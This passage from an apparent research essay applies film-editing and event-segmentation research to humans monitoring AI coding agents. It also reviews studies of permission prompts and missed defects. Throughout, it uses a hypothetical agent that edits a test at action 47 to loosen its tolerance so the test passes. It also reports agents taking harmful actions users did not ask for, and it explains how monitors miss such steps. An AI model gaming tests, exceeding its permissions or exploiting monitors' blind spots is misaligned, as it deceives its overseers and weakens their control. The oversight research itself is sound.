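*Grounding the Attentional Boost Effect in Events and the Efficient Brain* (Swallow, Broitman and colleagues, 2022) describes studies that interrupted films about once a minute to test memory for an object that had been on the screen five seconds earlier. Memory was worse if an event boundary had occurred during those five seconds. But viewers remembered an object better if it had been visible when a boundary occurred, and this advantage was greatest when they had to retrieve it from the previous event. In a brain-imaging study with the same five-second delay, Swallow, Barch and colleagues found that the hippocampus, a region involved in long-term memory, was more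 active during retrieval if a new event had begun during the delay. After a boundary, people seem to have to retrieve from long-term memory what they would otherwise still have in mind.

The same thing happens with text. Zacks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a story mentioned an object, then continued either "a moment later" or "an hour later". After the longer jump, readers recognised the object less often and took longer to read a sentence that referred back to it.

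Trying to remember does not fully prevent the loss. Ongchoco and Xu (2024, *Visual event boundaries trigger forgetting despite active maintenance in visual working memory*) showed participants animations in which they seemed to walk through rooms with picture frames on the walls. Participants had to remember the image in one frame until they reached the next, and they forgot more if they passed through a doorway on the way.

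Not every effect of this kind is robust. *Shared and distinct cognitive processes across multiple virtual navigation tasks* reports tests on 24 people. When changes in a tone marked the boundaries, only one of three previously reported memory effects appeared, and participants remembered the order of items about as well across a boundary as within an event. With a feature film, they remembered order less well across boundaries. Meaningful changes of scene may affect memory more than arbitrary signals, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

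People who segment activity well also remember more of it. In Sargent and colleagues' study, participants marked coarse boundaries while watching films of about six minutes each, roughly the length of the invoice agent's run. After each film, they had seven minutes to write down what had happened. The more closely someone's boundaries matched the group's, the more actions they recalled (a correlation of 0.48). Segmentation still predicted recall after the researchers accounted for working memory, processing speed, general knowledge and memory for things like word lists. The relationship was as strong in older adults as in younger ones.

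Segmentation is therefore a plausible measure of whether a monitor is following an agent, and it is less intrusive than stopping the run to ask questions. It would not be enough by itself, since someone could mark every phase of the invoice run correctly without noticing that the agent had altered the test.

### Error, uncertainty or change?

Researchers disagree about what makes people update their event models. A viewer who relies on prediction error can update only after something unexpected happens. She could instead update when she becomes uncertain. When the man picks up the last plate, for example, she may already realise that she can't tell what he will do next.

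Zacks's own group has found support for this alternative. *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale* (Nguyen, Bezdek and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a computer model that tracks everyday activities. One updates when its predictions are wrong, and the other when its predictions are uncertain. Both resembled human segmentation, but the version based on uncertainty did so more closely. A follow-up, *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* (Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues, 2026), used both versions together to predict the boundaries that 30 people had marked in four films. Each version improved on the other's predictions, and together they explained about 20% of the variation in where people saw boundaries. The researchers estimated that any model could explain at most 36%, because people differ so much in where they mark boundaries.

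Brain scans of 45 other people who watched the same films were consistent with this. Boundaries from the two versions were associated with changes in partly different brain regions. Some changes also began about 12 seconds before the boundaries people had marked, which fits the idea that viewers start to update before an event is over. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people probably use both signals. They add that the variation they could not explain may arise because viewers try to infer the hidden cause of what they see, such as a person's goal, and perceive a boundary when they are unsure of that cause.

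Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025) challenge event segmentation theory more directly in *Prediction error is out of context*. They argue that people divide experience when one stable context changes to another, whether or not the change is surprising. Their participants looked at series of photographs and judged each one by a rule, such as whether they liked the object. Afterwards, they saw pairs of photographs and said which had come first. People find this harder when an event boundary lies between the two.

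In the first experiment, with 40 participants, a single photograph with its own category, rule and reward interrupted the series every six items. This hardly affected memory for order. Participants judged the order correctly for 68% of pairs within an event and 64% of pairs across a boundary. In the second experiment, also with 40 participants, each new rule and reward lasted for six photographs, and the figures were 70% within an event and 58% across a boundary.

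In the third experiment, 53 people saw both kinds of series. This time, odd photographs did make order harder to remember (64% against 57%), but only lasting changes made photographs on either side of a boundary seem further apart in time. In the fourth experiment, 70 people saw a counter in half of the series that showed how many items were left before the next change. The counter removed the surprise, but the changes divided memory just as strongly as they did without it.

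Güler and colleagues make a good case that an event boundary can occur without surprise. Their evidence that surprise alone isn't enough to create one is weaker, given the third experiment, and they acknowledge that a strong enough shock, such as a threatening image, might be enough. They also inferred boundaries from memory for unrelated photographs, which have no goal or plot to predict, whereas someone watching an agent fix a bug has much more to base predictions on.

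One way to bring the accounts closer together is to measure how much an observation changes what a viewer expects next, rather than how unlikely it was. This measure is called Bayesian surprise. *Dynamic data visualizations as events*, a study of how people segment animated maps, cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which Bayesian surprise predicted boundaries better than unlikelihood did. An odd photograph may be unlikely, but if the series then continues as before, the photograph gives the viewer little reason to change her expectations.

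### What experience adds

Prediction depends on knowledge, so experts and novices should see different boundaries. Zacks and colleagues illustrate this with baseball, where all the players run off the field at the end of an inning. Fans expect this, but it may surprise someone who has never seen a game. The example is an illustration, not an experimental result. People need little experience to find boundaries in everyday actions. Even infants of 10 and 11 months looked longer at a film that paused in the middle of an action than at one that paused when the actor had completed a goal.

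Sargent and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of knowledge. They asked participants to list the usual steps in shopping for groceries, getting ready for work and going out to eat. Those who listed more of the common steps agreed more with the group about event boundaries (a correlation of 0.33) and recalled more of the films (0.52). The films showed other activities, so the test measured general familiarity with routines rather than expertise in the activities shown.

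People can also learn units from repetition alone. In experiments with cartoon clips, viewers who had repeatedly seen the same arbitrary sequence came to treat it as one unit. They placed the boundary at its end rather than at a more striking change in the middle. Experienced users of coding agents have seen the sequence "edit, run the tests, read the result" many times. If they also come to see it as one unit, they can follow the agent with less effort, but they may pay less attention to the individual steps.

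Knowing how agents usually behave is therefore different from knowing what a correct repair looks like. This distinction would fit Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that experience with Python, but not with agents, was associated with repairing more silent defects. However, their study did not measure segmentation, and there are simpler explanations, such as better programmers writing better checks.

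Someone who knows too little about an activity may not see clear event boundaries in it. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* suggests that viewers who can't make out the trend in an animated map can't form a stable event model, so their prediction error stays high and has no clear peaks. A novice watching an agent work on unfamiliar code may likewise find every action about equally surprising.

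### Where the boundaries fall in the invoice run

The table lists the boundaries a programmer would probably mark if she did the button-press task while watching the agent fix the invoice test. These predictions are based on which of the usual triggers change at each point.

| Moment | What changes | Probable boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Between actions 20 and 21 | The agent stops reading files and tries to make the failure happen | Coarse |
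| Between actions 28 and 29 | It has seen the failure, which gives it a reason to edit the code | Coarse |
| Between actions 40 and 41 | It leaves the code and runs tests to check the repair | Coarse |
| Action 47 | It edits the test once, then returns to running tests | Fine, if any |
| Between actions 55 and 56 | It stops testing and writes to the user | Coarse |

She would probably mark other boundaries too. The five phases last 72 seconds on average, much longer than the coarse units people marked in films, so she might divide the two minutes of reading whenever the agent started reading a different part of the program.

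Little makes action 47 stand out. The object changes, because the agent is now editing the test, but its apparent goal is still to get the test to pass, and it runs tests again six seconds later. In this respect, the action resembles the odd photograph in Güler and colleagues' first experiment. It also falls in the middle of a phase, where people in the slideshow study spent less time on each picture. According to *Attentional profiles linked to event segmentation are robust to missing information*, viewers are slower to notice missing film when the gap falls inside an event than at a boundary.

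However, the test that fails just before action 47 gives a reason to expect the opposite. A programmer who thought the repair would work should be surprised and unsure what the agent will do next, and both prediction error and uncertainty should make her more alert in time for action 47. Whether this helps depends on what she expects. After a failed test, she would naturally expect another edit, and action 47 is an edit. Her prediction will seem correct unless she notices which file the agent is editing or reads the new one-dollar tolerance.

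Even if she notices, she has to remember from actions 21 to 28 that the test was right. She has probably passed two coarse boundaries since then, when the agent began editing and when it began testing. If boundaries affect her memory of the agent's work as they affect people's memory of films and stories, she has to recall that fact from an earlier event rather than from her current picture of what is going on.

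Researchers could test all of this by running Newtson's task on agent traces. Programmers would watch recorded runs and press a key at each event boundary, once at a fine grain and once at a coarse one. Half of them would see the original invoice run, and the other half would see a version in which action 47 properly repairs the code. If both groups pressed the key equally often at that point, the programmers would be segmenting by the kind of action rather than its effect. In that case, a trace that marked only the boundaries people naturally see would leave out action 47.

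## What film editing shows about broken-up streams

An AI agent's trace is full of jumps. One line may show a file that calculates invoices, the next an error message and the next a different file, with nothing to connect them. Popular films jump even more often. A film can have up to two or three thousand cuts, or instant changes from one camera shot to another, according to *Sequences in popular cinema generate inconsistent event segmentation* (Cutting, 2019). The 210 films measured in *The evolution of pace in popular movies* (Cutting, 2016) lasted 108 minutes on average. At that length, two or three thousand cuts would mean a new shot every two to three seconds.

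Most people find a film easier to follow than a log, even though the invoice agent acts only every six seconds. Part of the reason is that only about 10% of cuts change the scene. The rest join shots within a scene, and film-makers have had a century to learn how to make those cuts easy to follow. Researchers have tested these cuts on film and television viewers, not on people watching agents, so the results can only suggest how broken up a trace can be before someone monitoring it loses track.

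### How a cut goes unnoticed

Film-makers join shots using rules called continuity editing, so that viewers can follow the action across cuts. A scene usually opens with an establishing shot, which shows the place and where the characters are, and then moves in closer. During a conversation, the camera stays on one side of an imaginary line between the two speakers, so that each keeps facing the same way on the screen. If a character looks at something off screen, the next shot shows what she sees. Film-makers found these rules by trial and error and were using most of them by 1918, as Smith, Levin and Cutting (2012) explain in *A Window on Reality*, a review of research on how people perceive films.

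Another rule is to cut in the middle of a movement, which editors call a match-on-action cut. *Match-Action* (Smith and Martin-Portugues Santacreu, 2016) gives an example from the film *Six Days Seven Nights*. Anne Heche's character unexpectedly drops out of a plane in one shot and crashes face first into the sand in the next. The whole picture changes at the cut, but her fall has already drawn viewers' eyes to her and made them expect a landing. The new shot shows the landing, so they have little reason to compare anything else in the two pictures.

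Smith and Henderson asked people to report every cut they saw in clips from feature films. Participants missed 32.4% of match-on-action cuts and 25.1% of cuts between two characters in the same scene, but only 9.4% of cuts between scenes. They were looking for cuts and had no other task, so ordinary viewers presumably notice even fewer.

Smith and Martin-Portugues Santacreu tested what hides a cut by removing the movement before the cut, after it, or both in 80 film clips of about 20 seconds, each with one match-on-action cut. When the clips had sound, the 27 people whose results were analysed missed 14.1% of the intact cuts, 11.5% of those without the earlier movement, 7.8% of those without the later movement and 6.7% of those without either. Removing the earlier movement made no reliable difference, although film editors tend to stress it. When the clips were silent, none of the removals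 reliably changed how many cuts people missed.

Viewers therefore seem to miss a cut when something continues across it in both the picture and the soundtrack. A text log has no movement or sound, so only the agent's goal can continue from one line to the next, and the reader has to be able to see that goal.

Most film viewers have had years of practice, so some of their ability to follow cuts may be learned. Schwan and Ildirar showed short films to adults in a remote community in Turkey who had never seen film or television. These viewers could accurately describe an edited sequence only if a familiar action continued across the cut. In a follow-up study, first-time viewers understood many kinds of cut but struggled when the film had not clearly established the activity beforehand, or when they had to infer what a character intended. Similarly, a programmer new to agents may easily follow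 an agent that edits a file and then tests it, but get lost when it opens a settings file and she has to guess why.

### Breaks in action and breaks in place

Magliano and Zacks (2011), in *The impact of continuity editing in narrative film on event segmentation*, studied which kinds of break lead viewers to see a new event. They sorted the edits in a commercially produced film into three degrees of continuity. The table gives invented examples of each degree and, in the last column, a rough equivalent for an agent.

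| What the edit keeps or breaks | In a film | In an agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| Space, time and action all continue | A boy climbs a wall, then a close-up of his hands on the bricks | The agent reads further down the same file |
| Space or time breaks, but the action continues | The boy runs out of one street and into another, still chased by the same gang | The agent opens a second file to look for the same fault |
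| The action breaks, as well as space or time | The boy runs away, then his mother cooks dinner | The agent stops editing code and writes its report |

Participants watched a film and divided it into meaningful events, and the researchers recorded their brain activity with functional MRI. Breaks in action had the biggest effect on where people saw event boundaries, while breaks in space and time had only minor effects. To take an invented example, most viewers would see a chase through two streets as one event.

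The scans showed large, brief increases in activity in early visual areas at edits, as expected when the whole picture changes. In areas that do more complex processing, breaks in space or time produced a very different pattern of activity from breaks in action. Magliano and Zacks take this as evidence that specialised processes let viewers see the action as continuous when the place or time changes. They conclude that commercial editing helps viewers understand events that continue across such breaks.

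Zacks, Speer and colleagues studied the children's film *The Red Balloon* in *The brain's cutting-room floor*, and Smith and colleagues describe similar results from that work. Viewers marked event boundaries at cuts that came with large changes in action, but not at cuts that only changed the viewpoint within a scene. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Zacks worked on both. *Rethinking Naturalistic Movie Neuroimaging Through Film Form*, a 2026 review of a wider set of studies, draws the compatible conclusion that people respond more strongly to a cut when the change in the story is deeper and harder to predict.

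If this carries over to agents, the number of files an agent visits should matter less than whether a monitor can see that it is still doing the same thing. The 20 reading actions at the start of the invoice run could cover 20 different files and still seem like one event, but they would look like 20 unexplained jumps if the trace didn't show the agent's purpose.

The result is less reassuring for action 47, where the agent loosens the test. The clearest warning in the trace is the agent's edit to a file it should have left alone. People may miss that change of file, just as film viewers easily overlook a change of place when the action seems to continue.

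The classification also leaves out breaks in action that happen without a break in space or time, which are common in agents. In the film, a break in action always came with one of the other two, but an agent can switch from reading a file to rewriting it without leaving the page. Someone monitoring the agent would then have to notice the most important kind of break without a change of scene.

### Fast alternation and disagreement between viewers

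Viewers disagree about event boundaries in popular films too. Cutting used data from eight viewers who had segmented 24 films released between 1940 and 2010, with three viewers for each film. They watched each film once for pleasure, then went through it frame by frame and noted where each new event began. All three viewers marked a new event at 8% of the shots, and none did at 85%. They disagreed about the other 7%, so all three marked only about half of the shots that at least one of them marked.

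Much of the difficulty came from sequences, which are runs of short, scene-like units that belong together. A chase, for example, may alternate between the hunter and the hunted. *The Social Network* has a three-minute sequence that switches 15 times between Mark Zuckerberg writing code in his room and students partying at Harvard's clubs, with music throughout. Each switch changes the place and the characters, as many ordinary scene boundaries do.

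Viewers marked 85% of the changes of place, character or time between ordinary scenes, but only 44% of those within sequences. In montages, where each shot may show a different place or moment, they marked only 15%, close to the 4% for cuts with no such change. When a film changes scene often enough, viewers seem to treat the whole run of changes as one event.

Cutting found that viewers marked changes less consistently when shots were shorter, when the camera was closer and when music was playing. Together, these three features accounted for 26% of the variation in how many viewers marked a change. He did not alter the films, so this doesn't prove that the music or the short shots caused viewers to miss boundaries. Film-makers may use both in passages they already want viewers to see as continuous.

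Coding agents often produce something like a chase sequence in a film. Suppose an agent edits a file and then runs the tests, and does this ten times in two minutes. One programmer might see 20 events and another might see one, "trying to fix it", and both would be right. But the second programmer is less likely to notice that the seventh edit was to a different file.

This also makes it harder to use segmentation to measure whether a monitor is following. When the group is split on where the event boundaries are, as it often is during fast alternation, a person's disagreement with the group is only weak evidence that they aren't following.

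Even with days to think, viewers also don't always agree on how to divide a film into its main parts. For *Large-scale narrative events in popular cinema*, Cutting and Armstrong showed seven films to a class of undergraduates, with 13 to 17 students watching each. Over the following days, the students used a numbered list of the film's contents to divide it into two to six parts, and wrote an essay justifying their choice. The average correlation between one student's divisions and everyone else's ranged from a weak 0.25 for the science fiction film *Source Code* to a strong 0.82 for the war film *Passage to Marseille*.

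The number of cuts in a film had little to do with how many parts the students saw. They divided Hitchcock's *Rope*, which has only 11 shots, into 4.6 parts on average, and *Source Code*, which has 1,478, into 4.8. The instructions kept these numbers close together by allowing no more than six parts, but people can evidently find large units in a film with almost no cuts and need not find more in one with over a thousand. An agent's run with ten times as many actions may therefore still have only a handful of phases, although a monitor has to understand the run to see them.

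### Where viewers look and what they understand

Viewers of an edited film tend to look at the same part of the screen at the same time. In *What Would Jaws Do?*, Loschky, Larson and colleagues (2015) asked whether people who understand a film differently also look at it differently. They used a 12-second clip from the James Bond film *Moonraker*, in which a villain called Jaws falls through the sky and his parachute fails. The last three of its six shots alternate between Jaws and a circus tent. Film-makers use this alternation to suggest that two lines of action will meet, and here the viewer should realise that Jaws will land on the tent.

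Half of the participants saw only the clip, and the other half also saw nearly three minutes of the film before it. In the first experiment, with 98 people, the film stopped after each of the clip's six shots, and participants typed what they thought was happening. Of the 49 who had seen the earlier part, 40 predicted that Jaws would land on the tent, compared with 24 of the 49 who had not. The group without the context more often just mentioned a tent or building, by 40 to 26. In a separate experiment on event segmentation, people with the context were also more likely to see the six shots as belonging together.

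Viewers in both groups nevertheless mostly looked at the same things at the same times, with only slightly more agreement among those who had the context. Loschky and colleagues call this the tyranny of film, because the editing controls where people look almost regardless of what they understand.

The group without context was in much the same position as a programmer who checks on an agent halfway through its run. She may correctly see that it is editing a test, as the viewers saw a tent, but not realise what will follow. If she starts watching at action 47, she has seen none of the earlier evidence that the test was right.

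The results also show that people can look at the right place without understanding what is happening, so eye tracking would be a poor way to check whether someone is following a film like this one. It might work better for agent traces, because no director is guiding the eyes of the person monitoring them, and because studies of reading have found that comprehension clearly affects eye movements. Even there, eye movements don't reflect comprehension closely enough to be used alone, so researchers would also have to question the people monitoring.

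### How fast the cuts can come

Film shots have become much shorter. Smith and colleagues report that in a sample of 160 Hollywood-style films, the average shot fell from about 15 seconds in 1935 to about 3.5 seconds in 2010. *Temporal fractals in movies and mind* reports a similar fall, from about 10 seconds in 1950 to about 4 in 2010. The decline seems to have stopped around 2000, according to Salt's *End of the Great Speed-Up* (2022).

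The history shows that audiences can follow a new shot every four seconds for two hours, at least when professionals have chosen the shots. Viewers might be able to follow even faster cutting, since film-makers could have stopped shortening shots for reasons of taste or cost, and an average doesn't show how fast the fastest passages are.

Scenes have shortened too, from about 90 seconds in 1940 to about 50 in 2010, according to *Temporal fractals in movies and mind*. A modern film therefore has roughly 12 shots per scene. The invoice run, with 60 actions in five phases, averages 12 actions per phase, so by this measure it is no more broken up than a modern film, and it is slower.

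Comparing an agent's trace to a film makes the trace seem easier to follow than it is, because a viewer can take in most of a shot at a glance, while a trace has to be read. An average reader gets through about 16 words in four seconds. If each line of a trace were shown for only that long, like a shot, it could contain one short sentence and no code.

Experiments on television suggest that the kind of cut matters more than the number. In *The effects of edits on arousal, attention, and memory for television messages*, Lang, Zhou and colleagues (2000) varied how often the camera changed within a scene, from slow to very fast. As the rate rose, viewers remembered more and became more aroused, according to both their own reports and physiological measures. A camera change may renew viewers' attention, and they have little new to work out if the scene stays the same.

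Cuts between unrelated scenes are more demanding. In 1999, Lang and others found no sign of overload until a 30-second television message contained ten or more of these cuts, or about one every three seconds. This is the closest these studies come to a threshold, but it applies to remembering the main point of short television messages, so it can't serve as a speed limit for agents. Someone monitoring an agent has to remember details and judge them, which would probably become difficult at a slower pace.

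The figure is still useful for thinking about several agents at once. One agent that acts every three seconds also produces ten actions in 30 seconds, but most of them belong to the same task. If two agents each act every six seconds and their actions alternate in a single feed, the total is the same, but every new line jumps to an unrelated task. The feed then switches tasks at the rate where television viewers began to struggle.

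In *Chaotic and Fast Audiovisuals Increase Attentional Scope but Decrease Conscious Processing* (2018), Andreu-Sánchez, Martín-Pascual and colleagues compared brain activity in people watching classical, orderly editing and fast, disorderly editing. They report that frontal areas were more active with the orderly style and visual areas were more active with the disorderly one. In a later summary, Andreu-Sánchez and Martín-Pascual (2019) conclude that chaotic, fast material widens attention but reduces conscious processing.

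That would be bad news for anyone watching a rapid, jumbled trace, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers analysed brain activity in the second after each cut, which doesn't show how much viewers understood. One measure, the synchronisation of brain activity, did not differ between the styles (Medical Xpress, *Dynamic audiovisuals increase spectator attention, inhibit conscious processing*, 2018). The disorderly version was also faster, so the comparison can't separate the effect of speed from that of disorder. The distinction matters for agent traces because a designer can put actions in a clearer order without slowing the agent down.

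People tolerate very fast changes of view within a scene but seem to struggle at much lower rates when each cut brings something unrelated, so these studies don't support any general limit on cuts per minute. A limit for agents would probably have to count changes of task or purpose, and no one has measured what that limit is.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

Unlike a film, an agent's log isn't arranged to be easy to follow. When the agent opens a file, nothing like an establishing shot shows which part of the program the file belongs to. The log also includes the dull parts an editor would cut, such as a search that finds nothing.

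Some of an agent's jumps come with a natural cue. If an error message names a file and the agent then opens that file, the message works rather like a character's glance before a cut to what she is looking at. But the monitor can use this cue only if the trace shows the results of tool calls as well as the calls.

Film viewers also don't have to look for mistakes, and they miss a lot of them. Levin and Simons made films in which one actor replaced another across a match-on-action cut, or in which clothes and props changed during a conversation. Only 33% of viewers spontaneously reported the changes. Smith and colleagues conclude that people track only as much of a scene as they need to follow the story, and they note that viewers noticed changes more often in objects that interested them.

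This is an efficient way to use attention when watching a film, because a viewer who misses a change in the colour of a scarf will still understand the conversation. But a programmer who follows the story of the invoice run just as well (the test failed, the agent worked on it, the test passed) will miss the only thing that went wrong. The fact that people follow films easily is therefore weak evidence that they could oversee an agent at the same pace.

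Viewers' knowledge of the places in a film is patchy too. Smith and colleagues describe research in which people saw stills of two locations from a television series and judged whether the second was to the left or right of the first. Fans of *Friends*, filmed in front of a studio audience from a limited set of camera positions, did better the more episodes they had seen, but fans of *ER*, where the camera moved freely, did not. Watching an agent jump around a large program for hours may likewise teach a programmer little about how the program's parts fit together, unless the screen always shows them in the same arrangement.

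The main danger in borrowing from film is that a smooth cut can hide missing action. Hecht and Kalkofen (2009) had people adjust the timing of a cut in computer-animated sequences until the movement looked as smooth and correct as possible. Participants consistently preferred versions that left out a little of the action. *Perceptual oddities* reviews work by Levin and colleagues, who inserted gaps or overlaps of 400 milliseconds at cuts. These did not affect how continuous the film seemed to viewers unless the researchers told them to examine the edits. Viewers can even perceive continuity when advertisements and music videos cut between unrelated scenes with matching movements.

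Those gaps last a fraction of a second, but a trace can leave out whole actions. The principle may still hold, because a reader who expects a repair to lead to a passing test has no reason to suspect anything is missing between the two. If a trace showed the failed test at action 46 and then the passing test at action 48, it would read more smoothly without action 47.

Telling monitors to examine the joins might help, as it did in the study by Levin and colleagues. But Smith and Henderson's participants were looking for cuts and still missed almost a third of the best-hidden ones.

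## Why monitors approve harmful steps and miss defects

People can miss things in a film or a live trace because it keeps moving, whereas an agent that asks for permission stops until they answer. In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. If every action from number 21 onwards in the invoice run needed approval, action 47, where the agent loosens the test, would be its 27th request. The programmer could take as long as she liked over it, but experiments suggest that she might well approve the edit anyway.

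### Approving a dangerous command

Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments before it made auto mode the default. Auto mode hands approval to a classifier, a second AI model that blocks actions it classifies as risky. To compare it with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

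Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary work, Claude Code users refuse 3% of all permission prompts. The two groups are different people, but if the figures are comparable, testers late in a session were only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than users are to refuse any command.

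The decline is harder to interpret than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than following the same people as they got tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the people who saw it late may have included more who clicked through prompts without reading them.

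The set-up may also have made the testers look worse than developers at work. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have assumed, correctly, that a command in a test environment could do no real harm. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous, while the danger of action 47 is much less obvious. Anthropic also gives no figure for how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so some of the 143 may have been generally cautious rather than good at spotting danger.

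Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a low human score helped its case for auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. That included 800 that a tester had approved, while testers caught only six that the classifier allowed. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that 11% of harmful commands still get through. The test also suited the classifier, which Anthropic designed to block destructive and irreversible actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic conceded there that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

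According to the same article, auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without a check by the classifier, because the user can review those edits later. Action 47 is such an edit, so the classifier, which caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, would not have checked it.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the experiment's result but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier.

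### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported 93% in March. Careful reviewers could also have a high approval rate. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. The rate is worrying only because people in the experiment also approved commands they should have refused.

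Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't simply approve everything an agent puts in front of them. They may well read plans more carefully than commands, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan, since they can dislike an approach that is safe. The rejection rate also doesn't measure how many bad plans they approve.

Part of the difference probably comes from what the screen shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how products ask for approval. Plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most approval prompts give the least, showing a single line of raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would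 do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine and may give even a careful programmer no reason to refuse, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

In 80 of the reports, the user had turned approval off, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. So the 97% covers only the prompts that people had not already switched off.

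People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines of a file, were less likely to approve actions without close review for four of the seven action types, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. However, these are developers' own accounts, and careful people may both read diffs and think before approving.

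### Missing defects in finished code

Programmers miss defects even in code they have in front of them, which uninformative prompts can't explain. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people each completed six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed the supplied checks, and one with a visible failure and a comment pointing it out. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, so passing them didn't guarantee that the code was correct.

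In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. People resolved this defect most often. The one they resolved least often was in a timetable task, where the code merged classes that were back to back but didn't overlap.

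Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They didn't check more often in the second round, but their checks addressed the actual requirements in more of the tasks (63%, up from 50%), and they recognised the defect more often (54%, up from 31%). Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, began to suspect a trap and checked more thoroughly. The improvement may therefore come partly from suspicion of the experiment, as well as from practice.

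Participants' confidence was high even when they missed the defect, and it hardly changed between rounds. On silent-defect tasks it averaged 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second. People had a better sense of how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Asking reviewers how carefully they checked may therefore reveal more than asking how sure they are, at least when comparing a person's answers with their own earlier ones.

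Time was also a better guide than confidence to whether participants had resolved the defect, since they spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they did. That time includes repairing the code, so the gap doesn't show that a few more minutes of checking would have exposed a missed defect. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they resolved a defect, compared with 43% when they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking, so a monitor who appears idle is not necessarily inattentive.

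A visible failure didn't make people more careful for long. Participants resolved about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen the visible failure in that round. Detection was better only on the task right after the failure, and a single correct task in between seemed to undo the benefit. The evidence is weak, but it fits older research that found people monitor automation less closely when it has been reliable.

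### Habit, fatigue, rarity, plausibility or expertise

A programmer might approve a bad step out of habit or because she is tired. Harmful steps may be so rare that she doesn't expect one. The step may also look right, or she may not know enough to see that it is wrong. These explanations call for different remedies. For example, rest should help with fatigue but not with a lack of knowledge.

The experiments can separate some of them, as the table shows.

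| Explanation | 1,053 testers approving commands | 36 programmers checking code |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Could explain the fall from 17% to 5% | Six tasks give little time to form one, but people may bring one with them |
| Fatigue | Could also explain the fall | Unlikely, since people did better in the second round |
| Rarity of errors | Possible, with one dangerous command per session | Unlikely, since four of the six tasks contained an error |
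| Plausible output | Unlikely for anyone who read and understood the command | Likely, since the defective code passed its checks |
| Weak expertise | Not tested | Likely, since better Python programmers resolved more defects |

Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, and this rose by only 12 percentage points by the end, so whatever built up during the sessions can't account for most of their failures. Testers may have brought a habit of approving from their own work, or they may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

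The testers' results look like a vigilance decrement, which is psychologists' term for a decline in detection over a long watch. But the results would look the same if the testers had reasonably concluded from 50 harmless prompts that the next would be harmless too. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some testers a break halfway through and telling others that several prompts would be dangerous. If only the break helped, the cause would be fatigue. In the silent-defect study, participants' physiological arousal fell gradually over the session while their detection improved, so becoming calmer or sleepier doesn't always make people worse at checking.

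Records of real code review cover much longer periods. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by agents on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on the code fell by 22% between people's first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

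Yu and colleagues think that habit under a growing workload is the best explanation. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely. However, comments are a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has little to say. If the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers were just as careful. The researchers didn't measure code quality directly and acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

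Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and skipping review when they were in a hurry. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

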